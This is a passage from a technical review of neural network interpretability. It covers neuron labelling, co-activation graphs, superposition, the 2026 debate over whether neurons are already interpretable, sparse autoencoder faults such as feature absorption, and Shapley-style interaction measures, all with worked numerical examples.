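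The method reports only the concept with the highest score, which can hide that a neuron responds to more than one. Suppose that 2,400 of the neuron's 5,000 pixels fall on cats and 2,200 on cars, and that each concept covers 20,000 pixels. The scores are 0.11 for "cat" and 0.10 for "car". Both pass the threshold, but the method labels the neuron a cat detector. If cats and cars have something in common that isn't on the list of concepts, the scores can't reveal that either.

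Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons match concepts better than other directions in activation space do. They randomly rotated a layer's activations, which mixes the neurons but keeps all the information, and found far fewer concept detectors. So the match between neurons and concepts was a property of the trained network, not an artifact of the scoring method.

### Correlations as relations

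A list of named neurons doesn't show how the neurons relate to one another. Horta and Mileo (2019), in *Towards Explaining Deep Neural Networks Through Graph Analysis*, proposed finding these relations in the same recordings of activations. In their co-activation graph, the nodes are hidden neurons and output classes, and the edge between two nodes is the correlation of their activations over a dataset. Standard graph-analysis tools then apply. Community detection finds groups of nodes with strong links to one another, and centrality scores identify the best-connected nodes.

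Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) extended the work to datasets and image classifiers of varying complexity. They looked for central neurons and for classes that the graph placed close together. They then compared the groups of similar classes with the classifier's behavior, since it would probably confuse classes that share many neurons. Agreement between the two shows that the graph contains information about the network. But it is a weak test of the edges, because cats and dogs look alike, and a graph built from the photographs alone might also place them together.

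We can calculate the co-activation graph of network A exactly from its activations on the four inputs.

| Pair | Correlation | Actual connection |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0.82 | none |
| h1 and y | 0 | weight +1 |
| h2 and y | −0.58 | weight −2 |

The strongest edge joins h1 and h2, which are in the same layer and have no weight between them. They rise together because both receive x1 and x2. There is no edge between h1 and y, even though the network could never output 1 without h1. If the dataset happens to lack the input (0,0), the correlation between h1 and y becomes −1, and h1 looks like perfect evidence against an output of 1, although its weight is positive. This happens because h1 is highest exactly when h2 is active, and h2 lowers the score by more than h1 raises it.

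Correlation is therefore unreliable evidence of whether one unit drives another. Units with a common cause correlate without influencing each other, as detectors for whiskers and for fur would in any set of cat photographs. A real influence can also produce no correlation if another unit offsets it. And because correlation is symmetric, it doesn't show which unit influences the other, even when one does. The order of a network's layers gives the direction, since signals pass from earlier layers to later ones, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

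*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) also used the network's weights. For each picture of a class, it records which kernels respond most strongly in every layer and which kernels in the previous layer contributed most to them. It measures an earlier kernel's contribution by applying the connecting weights to that kernel's grid and taking the largest result. It then counts how often each kernel and connection ranked among the strongest across all pictures of the class, and selects the most important part of the graph with a version of PageRank, the algorithm once used to rank web pages. Hohman and colleagues called the result an attribution graph, although it summarises a whole class rather than a single input.

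Summit's best example is its graph for the tench, a freshwater fish, in an image classifier called InceptionV1. The graph contained kernels for hands and people, because many photographs of tench show an angler holding one up. An edge in Summit is better evidence than a correlation, since it follows a real connection that carried a strong signal. But keeping only the largest contributions favours those that raise an activation, so a unit like h2, which matters because it subtracts, would tend to be left out. The graph also shows only that hand detectors were active and passed signals on. One would have to cover up the hands in the photographs to find out whether the classifier needs them to recognise the fish.

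### The cat-and-car neuron

All of these methods assume that each node can be labeled with a single concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1 that did not seem to fit one label, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a circuit in which a pure car detector in one layer appeared to spread into several dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network was using spare capacity in the dog neurons to represent cars.

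This reading grew into the superposition hypothesis. Three features P, Q and R, for example, can share two neurons, n1 and n2, if their directions lie at 120 degrees to each other:

| Active feature | n1 | n2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| R | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The overlap of two directions is the sum of the products of their entries, and for each pair here it is −0.5. A later layer reads a feature by computing the overlap between the current activations and that feature's direction. When only P is active, the readings are 1 for P and −0.5 for the others, and a ReLU turns the −0.5s into 0, so all three readings are correct. When P and Q are both active, each reads only 0.5, and when all three are active, the activations sum to zero, so every feature reads 0. Sharing neurons therefore causes little error only when the features seldom occur together. Small networks that Elhage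 and colleagues trained in 2022 behaved this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that as the features were made rarer, the networks packed four features into three neurons, then three into two, then two into one. The article also relays a warning not to expect such neat arrangements in a model like GPT-4.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, trying to understand a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly is close to hopeless, because the features that share a neuron are grouped almost arbitrarily. But a neuron can also respond to several things without superposition, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* implies. In the earlier example, the two features rotated by 45 degrees shared their neurons even though there were enough neurons for each to have its own.

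### Labels written by a language model

Looking at neurons one at a time was far too slow for language models, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 received texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what activated the neuron. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other texts. An explanation scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real activations.

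The study covered 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. For only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, did an explanation capture more than half of the variance in the activations. An explanation can be right about every strong activation and still fail this test, so the figure isn't the share of neurons that make sense, though many readers took it that way. For example, a neuron's activation might be 10 on one word in a hundred, always the same kind of word, and randomly +1 or −1 on all other words. An explanation that predicts 10 for those words and 0 for the rest captures exactly half of the variance, so it fails, although the background it misses is only a tenth as strong as the signal. A low score can also mean that the explainer was poor, that one sentence was too short, or that the neuron does several unrelated things, and the score doesn't separate these cases. Some newer labelling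 systems allow for neurons that do several things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses several language-model agents to give one neuron several meanings.

### The claim that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata withdrew much of what he had once argued. He had worked on both *Zoom In* and the labelling project, and was now at the AI start-up Goodfire. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that the field misread its founding examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *I Can See Everything* as saying that he reached this view by looking again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and wondering for a few seconds what they might have in common.

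A description found that way could have been fitted to the images after the fact, so the neuron's responses to other images are better evidence. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push the activation the other way. All of these results follow from the label "V shape" and none from "cats and cars". However, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what connects them. Comparing its response to a bare V with its response to a cat's face with a rounded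 outline would show how much the response depends on the shape.

Two further arguments bear more directly on superposition. The first concerns the circuit from car to dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" in the dog neurons, some later neuron should read it back out, and Cammarata says that none does. He also knows of no second published circuit of this kind. The second comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and he judged 99–100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. He then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were correct, smaller networks should crowd more unrelated features together. Cammarata found instead that their neurons stood for broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.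 This does test the hypothesis, but its weakness is that Cammarata, who proposed the new account, also judged which categories count as natural.

He attributes the remaining polysemanticity mostly to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related roles during training that develop from earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

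Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 XL, activations can hardly fall below zero, so each neuron effectively has one pole. Many newer models compute each activation as a product of two numbers, one of which can be strongly negative. A large negative activation affects the output as much as a large positive one, so these neurons have two poles, and quite different inputs can activate each.

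| Share | Model | What was counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation predicts over half the variance |
| about 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 sampled neurons | one main meaning |
| about 90% | Qwen3-32B | poles, in a preliminary audit | one main job, often with related offshoots |

The 1.7% and 70% figures describe the same model judged by different standards. Sampling error accounts for only about 4 percentage points either way, so the difference comes from better tools and a more lenient test, in proportions that nobody has measured. The 90% figure also involves a different model and a different unit. The triangle of features above shows how much the unit can matter. Both of its neurons respond to several or all of the features, so neither has a single meaning. But three of their four poles respond to only one feature, even though the network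 was built to have superposition: the positive pole of n1 responds to P, the positive pole of n2 to Q, and the negative pole of n2 to R. thezvi, who thinks well of the essay, also says that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, and Cammarata himself warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

### Objections and later measurements

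Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too quick to count a mixture as a single thing. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This matters for the "iy" neuron, which also activates on "do it yourself". There may be a history that explains why it does, and in that sense the mixture isn't arbitrary. But someone who had only the label "iy" would not predict that the phrase activates the neuron, and explaining a decision requires labels that people can use to make such predictions.

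His other objection would hold even if every label were right. *Hindustan Times* reports his worry that researchers may understand part of a neuron's role but can't be sure they haven't missed the rest, since a neuron that looks harmless might have a quite different effect in combination with another. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood.

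Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and set out to test the rest by prediction. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few blocks of neurons and leaves the others idle. They sort a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier units cause them and how later units use them. Most neurons had one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. For instance, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

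Language-model agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Using these, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron when the alternatives were random text. This is an easy test, because random text seldom contains anything close to the neuron's subject. Passages about Utah would be a harder test of "Colorado". In the more demanding simulation test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They also had agents write new texts from the descriptions, and these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Together these results go well beyond the essay, because a description that only fit old examples should not succeed at producing new ones.

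These results don't show how far the descriptions hold on unusual inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results are based on and proposes testing on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also sensibly suggests that any explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

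On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's answer instead of what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron that responds to cats in one picture and cars in another, since it never has to add both together. Examining outputs is still useful, as their example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows. One neuron adds the word "John" both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John", but its contribution to the two answers is the same.

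One way to estimate how many neurons an explanation of one prediction would have to name is to switch off the weakest activations and see how much the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rises. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that the 92.2% leaves out a shared expert that is always on, and that with it included the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

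inneratom-ai also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number still rises. In the Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count goes from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. A study by the same group that will test the 90% figure by labelling neurons was still to come at the end of November. Even if it confirms the figure, Nanda's second objection gains force from these counts, since 286,000 well-named neurons for one piece of text are a very long list, and the list says nothing about how they combine.

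## Sparse features learned from activations

When a layer has too many active neurons to examine individually, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to describe it with fewer terms. The SAE approximates the layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately the sum matches the activations and how well a person or a language model can label the features. An SAE can do well on both measures even if the network doesn't use those features in its computation.

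### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of activations of all the neurons in a layer for one token. The encoder turns x into feature activations f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts the SAE's weights and biases to lower the loss

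L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activations. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total feature activation, and a larger λ produces fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature activations smaller.

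The three directions that shared two neurons in the earlier example can serve as a dictionary: P = (1, 0), Q = (−0.5, 0.87) and R = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose that the encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.1 for each feature, and that the decoder's bias is 0. For x = (2, 0.1), the feature activations are

P: ReLU(2 − 0.1) = 1.9

Q: ReLU(−1 + 0.09 − 0.1) = 0

R: ReLU(−1 − 0.09 − 0.1) = 0

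The decoder gives x̂ = 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0). With λ = 0.2, we can compare this result with two more accurate ones:

| Feature activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| P = 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| P = 2.06, Q = 0.12 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The SAE's loss is lowest when it leaves out the small second number, which may be noise or a weak feature that matters. The penalty also pushes every activation down, so the loss is lowest with P at 1.9, even though 2 would fit better.

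TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest feature activations for each token and set the rest to 0. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs named after nested Russian dolls, which put the features in a fixed order. In the paper's main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to rebuild the activations as well as possible on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and all 65,536. The loss adds up the five errors, which pushes the early features to be general.

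### From a one-layer model to Claude

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion tokens, and focused on an SAE with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron most correlated with this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

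Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is better evidence than the activations alone, because the SAE was trained without information about how the rest of the model uses those activations. If the feature had only reflected a pattern in the data, there would be no reason to expect its effect on the output to match its label.

Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to check. To judge more typical features, one of them rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from every level of activation. The median rating was 12 for features, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, which meant he could not guess what the neuron represented. The study covered only 162 features and neurons, and the rater was an author. Cammarata's much higher counts of interpretable neurons come from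 larger models and a different standard, so they don't directly contradict this result.

The 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. If deleting the layer's activations would raise the model's loss by 1, replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. These figures include the features that nobody can label, so they don't measure how much of the layer people understand.

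In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. A larger dictionary contained features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). A larger dictionary also rebuilds activations more accurately, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that it often does worse when researchers try to use its features. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore collected other tests, including tests of how well a few features detect a concept and whether ablating them removes that concept without disturbing others. By 2026, researchers had better SAEs than in 2023 and could measure several of their faults, but they had become less confident that the features are the network's own units.

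### Scoring a label by predicting where the feature is active

To score many labels, Bricken and colleagues adapted the method that Bills and colleagues had used for neurons. Claude wrote a label for each feature, then used it to predict the feature's activations on 60 passages of nine tokens each, making 540 predictions. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations. Half of the passages came from across the feature's range of activation, whereas Bills and colleagues had mixed the strongest examples with random text. For a rarely active feature, that mix mainly tests whether the label distinguishes strong activation from none.

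Bricken and colleagues also tested whether Claude could predict a feature's effect on the output from a label that describes the feature's inputs. Claude saw the label and a token, and judged whether the feature made that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were among those the feature promoted most, and the others were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

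Bussmann and colleagues set an easier task, in which a language model only had to predict which inputs would activate the feature. Such tests can miss a consistent exception to a label. Suppose a feature labelled "starts with S" activates on every word that starts with S except "short". If "short" appears once among 1,000 test words, the label is wrong for only that word and gets an almost perfect score. But it would mislead anyone trying to explain how the model spells "short".

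### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call splitting. Bricken and colleagues found this with base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. The distinction between letters and digits is useful to the model because two neighbouring digits form a single token, so a token with one digit is never followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore gives digits much less support as the next token.

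To trace how features split, Bricken and colleagues compared feature activations across dictionaries using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two features are active in exact proportion and 0 if they are never active together. Suppose a broad feature is equally active on 100 tokens and a narrow one is equally active on 25 of them. Their similarity over all tokens is 25/(√100 × √25) = 0.5, which understates how closely they are related. Over the narrow feature's 25 tokens alone, it is 1. Bricken and colleagues therefore computed the similarity over the tokens where each feature was active, took the larger value, and linked the two features if it exceeded about 0.4. Some narrow features combine parts of several broad ones, so the links do not form a simple tree.

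Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used spelling to measure splitting, because the correct answer is known. They trained a probe on the activations of only k features to recognise words that start with a given letter. If allowing one more feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted a split. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the right words with few false alarms. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for lower-case l. Splits like this do little harm, since both features are easy to label.

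Absorption does more harm because it leaves a gap in a feature that seems to have a clear meaning. In an SAE for Google's model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" feature that was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction pointed about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it affected the spelling far more than ablating any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

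A small example shows why training favours this arrangement. Suppose that starting with S adds (1, 0) to the activations and the word "short" adds (0, 1). Most S words then give (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both exactly:

| Dictionary | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | both features, at 1 each | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | only the second feature, at 1.41 | 0.28 |

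The second dictionary saves 0.12 by leaving "starts with S" inactive on "short". Its encoder can do this by computing ReLU(x1 − x2), which is 1 for the other S words and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. The gap therefore comes from the SAE's training and is not evidence of how the network spells.

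Chanin and colleagues measure absorption using words whose first letter a probe on the full activations identifies correctly. From these, they select the words on which the SAE's features for that letter are all inactive. They then ablate the active features and count an absorption if one has a clearly larger effect than any other and its direction points at least slightly along the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of all correctly identified words that show absorption, so 50 absorptions in 1,000 such words give a rate of 5%. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rate probably understates the problem because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed part. It also cannot be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information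 to a later token.

Matryoshka training removes much of the incentive for absorption. If the first feature in the example has to rebuild "short" alone, being inactive raises its squared error from 1 to 2, which far outweighs the saving of 0.12. With an average of 40 active features per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Labels for the two kinds of SAE scored about equally well, which confirms that a good average label score can coexist with frequent absorption.

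In 2026, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derived when a related outcome becomes cheaper, in which specific features collapse into a general one. They also call this absorption, although it runs the other way from the case of "short". Suppose that apple, banana and pear share a "fruit" direction, and each adds a part of its own with squared length α². If k of them are active, representing them separately costs λk, and representing only the shared direction costs λ for one feature plus an error of α²k. The shared direction alone is cheaper when

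λ > α²·k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two active fruits and 0.625 for five. The formula matched all 30 simulated settings, but the simulations only compared the losses of the two options, so they mostly checked the algebra. Trained SAEs, which can also mix the options, came close to the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, the features for families of related words followed the predicted ordering, even for families not used to choose the measure. Adding a family's general direction to the activations raised the logit of the general category, but adding a specific member's direction had a similar effect. This supports a role for the family as a whole but doesn't show that the model uses a separate "fruit" feature.

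### Co-occurrence and matching across layers

The usual measures of co-occurrence are the correlation of two features' activations and the Jaccard index of the two sets of tokens that activate them. Both depend heavily on the dictionary. In the first dictionary for "short", the feature for the word is active only when "starts with S" is also active, while in the second the two are never active together. A co-occurrence graph would link them in the first case and show them as mutually exclusive in the second, although the network and its activations are identical.

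Splitting causes a similar problem. The base64 features for letters and for digits respond to different tokens, so counting joint activations token by token wouldn't link them, even though they belong to the same strings. Counting over whole passages would link them, but it would also link features that merely appear in the same kinds of text. Claflin (2026) adds in *Feature Integration Spaces* that co-occurrence doesn't show what a network computes from a pair. For example, "fire" may occur often with both "hearth" and "forest", but it suggests comfort with "hearth" and danger with "forest".

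Researchers match features across layers mainly by comparing the features' directions or by correlating their activations on the same tokens. Comparing directions works best in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, because all layers share the same coordinates there. Correlating activations doesn't require shared coordinates. If a layer moves a concept from the direction (1, 0) to (0, 1), the activations can still correlate perfectly even though the directions have a similarity of 0. Leask and colleagues compared the two measures for dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that they agreed well for features with similar directions.

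Agreement within a layer doesn't guarantee agreement across layers. In Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues had to define a word family's direction differently in layers 6 and 11, and found no clear family structure in layer 3. Even when features in two layers match perfectly, the later layer may receive the feature unchanged or compute it again from the same input. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to change the earlier feature and measure whether the later one changes too.

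### Are these the network's own units?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a unique, complete set of indivisible features, which they call canonical units. They added features one at a time from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that made the rebuilt activations more accurate carried new information, while one that made them less accurate largely duplicated what was already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

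To test whether features can be divided, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts clearly carry meaning, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein feature may lie outside them. The result is better evidence that large dictionaries contain combined features than that the parts fully account for those features.

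Matryoshka training partly addresses this objection because its features overlap less and a single dictionary contains both general and specific ones. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that this training does not guarantee the same features in repeated runs or at different levels of sparsity. Leask and colleagues suggest treating dictionary size as a practical choice and trying several sizes for the task at hand. This is reasonable for finding a useful feature but less satisfactory for explaining a decision, because two dictionaries may then yield different explanations of the same output.

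Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* challenges the broader assumption that a network's activations consist entirely of such features and that a full list of them would explain what the network does. Leask and colleagues credit Smith with the following example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with one active at a time. Both can rebuild the activations exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the larger dictionary. If later layers use colour without regard to shape, its nine features are the wrong units for explaining those layers, even if the features have clear labels.

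Many uses of SAEs don't depend on the strong hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description. A feature can still support a limited claim if ablating it changes the output in the way its label predicts, as with the Arabic script feature. In the blue-square example, an experimenter could change only the colour part of the activations for each of the three shapes and check whether the output changes in the same way each time.

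A third objection concerns the shape of what the network represents. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that many concepts lie on curves and surfaces. The months, for example, form a circle in language models. If January sits at 30 degrees and July at 210, the midpoint of a straight line between them is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month. The point halfway round the circle from January to July is April. Goodfire showed the difference in a small model trained to predict pictures of a car in a valley. Moving the model's activations along the curve that represented the car's position moved the car smoothly in the predicted picture, while moving them in a straight line garbled the picture or made the car jump.

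The car experiment tested straight-line changes without using an SAE. Goodfire's evidence about SAEs comes from a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE rebuilt this curve from 23 features, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical correlation and the parties in legal opinions. None of the labels is about rhyme, so someone who read them one by one would miss what the features have in common.

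The features' directions and activations still contain the curve's shape, so it isn't necessarily lost. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work that reconstructed the days of the week as a cycle from a group of SAE features in GPT-2. Goodfire likewise says that curves can be recovered from SAE features, and calls SAEs valuable because they break a model into features on a large scale without labelled examples. An explanation involving such concepts would have to include the group of features and its geometry.

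Claflin raises a different objection, that the decoder can only add features together. If "surprise" and "birthday" together produce something that neither produces alone, an ordinary SAE must give the combination its own feature or leave it in the reconstruction error. Claflin added a component that helps reconstruct the activations using weighted sums of features and products of pairs of features. In OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model, training this component together with the SAE lowered the reconstruction error by 41.3%, from 0.275 to 0.162.

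Most of that gain probably does not come from combinations like the one in the birthday example. When Claflin trained the component after the SAE, the weighted sums supplied 95.5% of the correction, and he acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn what those sums capture. Better evidence for combinations comes from an intervention on one of the new component's 7,500 features, chosen because it was the most sensitive to differences in formality and emotion. Changing it affected the logits of formal and informal words differently depending on whether the words were emotional (p = 0.027). A result at least this strong would arise by chance about once in 37 tests, and Claflin reports this result for one feature in one model. The new features were also hard to label, because the examples that activated them most were often words like "that" or closing brackets, which give little idea of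 what is being combined.

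## Interactions between input features, measured by changing the input

To find out which parts of an input a network combines, an experimenter can remove them separately and together and compare the outputs. This doesn't require a learned dictionary or access to the hidden layers, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. Researchers disagree about whether the relations found this way describe the network's reasoning or only its outputs.

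For two features, the interaction is

I(1,2) = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

where f(first) is the output when only the first feature is present. In network A, the XOR network with hidden units h1 ("any on") and h2 ("both on"), the interaction on (1,1) is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 if a removed input becomes 0.

### Larger groups

With three features, part of the joint effect may come from pairs. The Harsanyi dividend, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the part of a group's effect that no smaller group accounts for:

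I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T)

Here f(T) is the output when only the features in T are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. A group's dividend is the output with the whole group present, minus the outputs with one member missing, plus those with two missing, and so on. For example, a three-input XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. Each single input has a dividend of 1, each pair has −2, and the triple has 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. The seven dividends add up to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, the output with all three inputs on.

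The Shapley value, a popular score for single features, divides each dividend equally among the group's members:

φ(i) = Σ_{S∋i} I(S)/|S|

In network A, each input's Shapley value is 1 − 2/2 = 0 on (1,1). It is also 0 on (0,0), so the Shapley values don't show the cancellation. Interaction indices extend the Shapley value to pairs of inputs, and they differ in how much of a larger group's dividend they assign to each pair inside it.

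| Measure for a pair S | Formula | Value in three-input XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | I(S) | −2 |
| Shapley interaction index | sum of I(T)/(size of T − 1) over groups T containing S | −2 + 4/2 = 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index of order 2 | sum of I(T)/(number of pairs in T) over the same groups | −2 + 4/3 = −0.67 |

The 0 is an average of opposite effects, since the first two inputs interact by −2 when the third is off and by +2 when it is on. *TT-FSI* (2026) speeds up the calculation of another index, Faithful Shapley Interaction, whose scores form the best-fitting surrogate with terms up to a chosen size. That index is also 0 here. An index of 0 therefore does not show that two features act independently. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes the related point that scores for small groups do not determine how much of the output remains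 unexplained.

### Reading interactions from weights and curvature

Twenty words form more than a million groups, so testing every group quickly becomes impossible. One alternative is to read interactions from the weights. As Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, point out, inputs can interact only if they feed a common hidden unit, because otherwise the network just adds their effects. They score a group S at each unit i in the first hidden layer:

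strength_i(S) = z_i × (the smallest absolute weight from a member of S to unit i)

The factor z_i is an upper limit on how much the unit can affect the output. It equals the product of the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, summed over all paths. The group's total strength is the sum of the units' contributions. In network A, h1 contributes 1 and h2 contributes 2, for a total of 3. This total does not reflect the size or sign of the −2. It also includes h1, although h1 simply adds the inputs when neither is negative.

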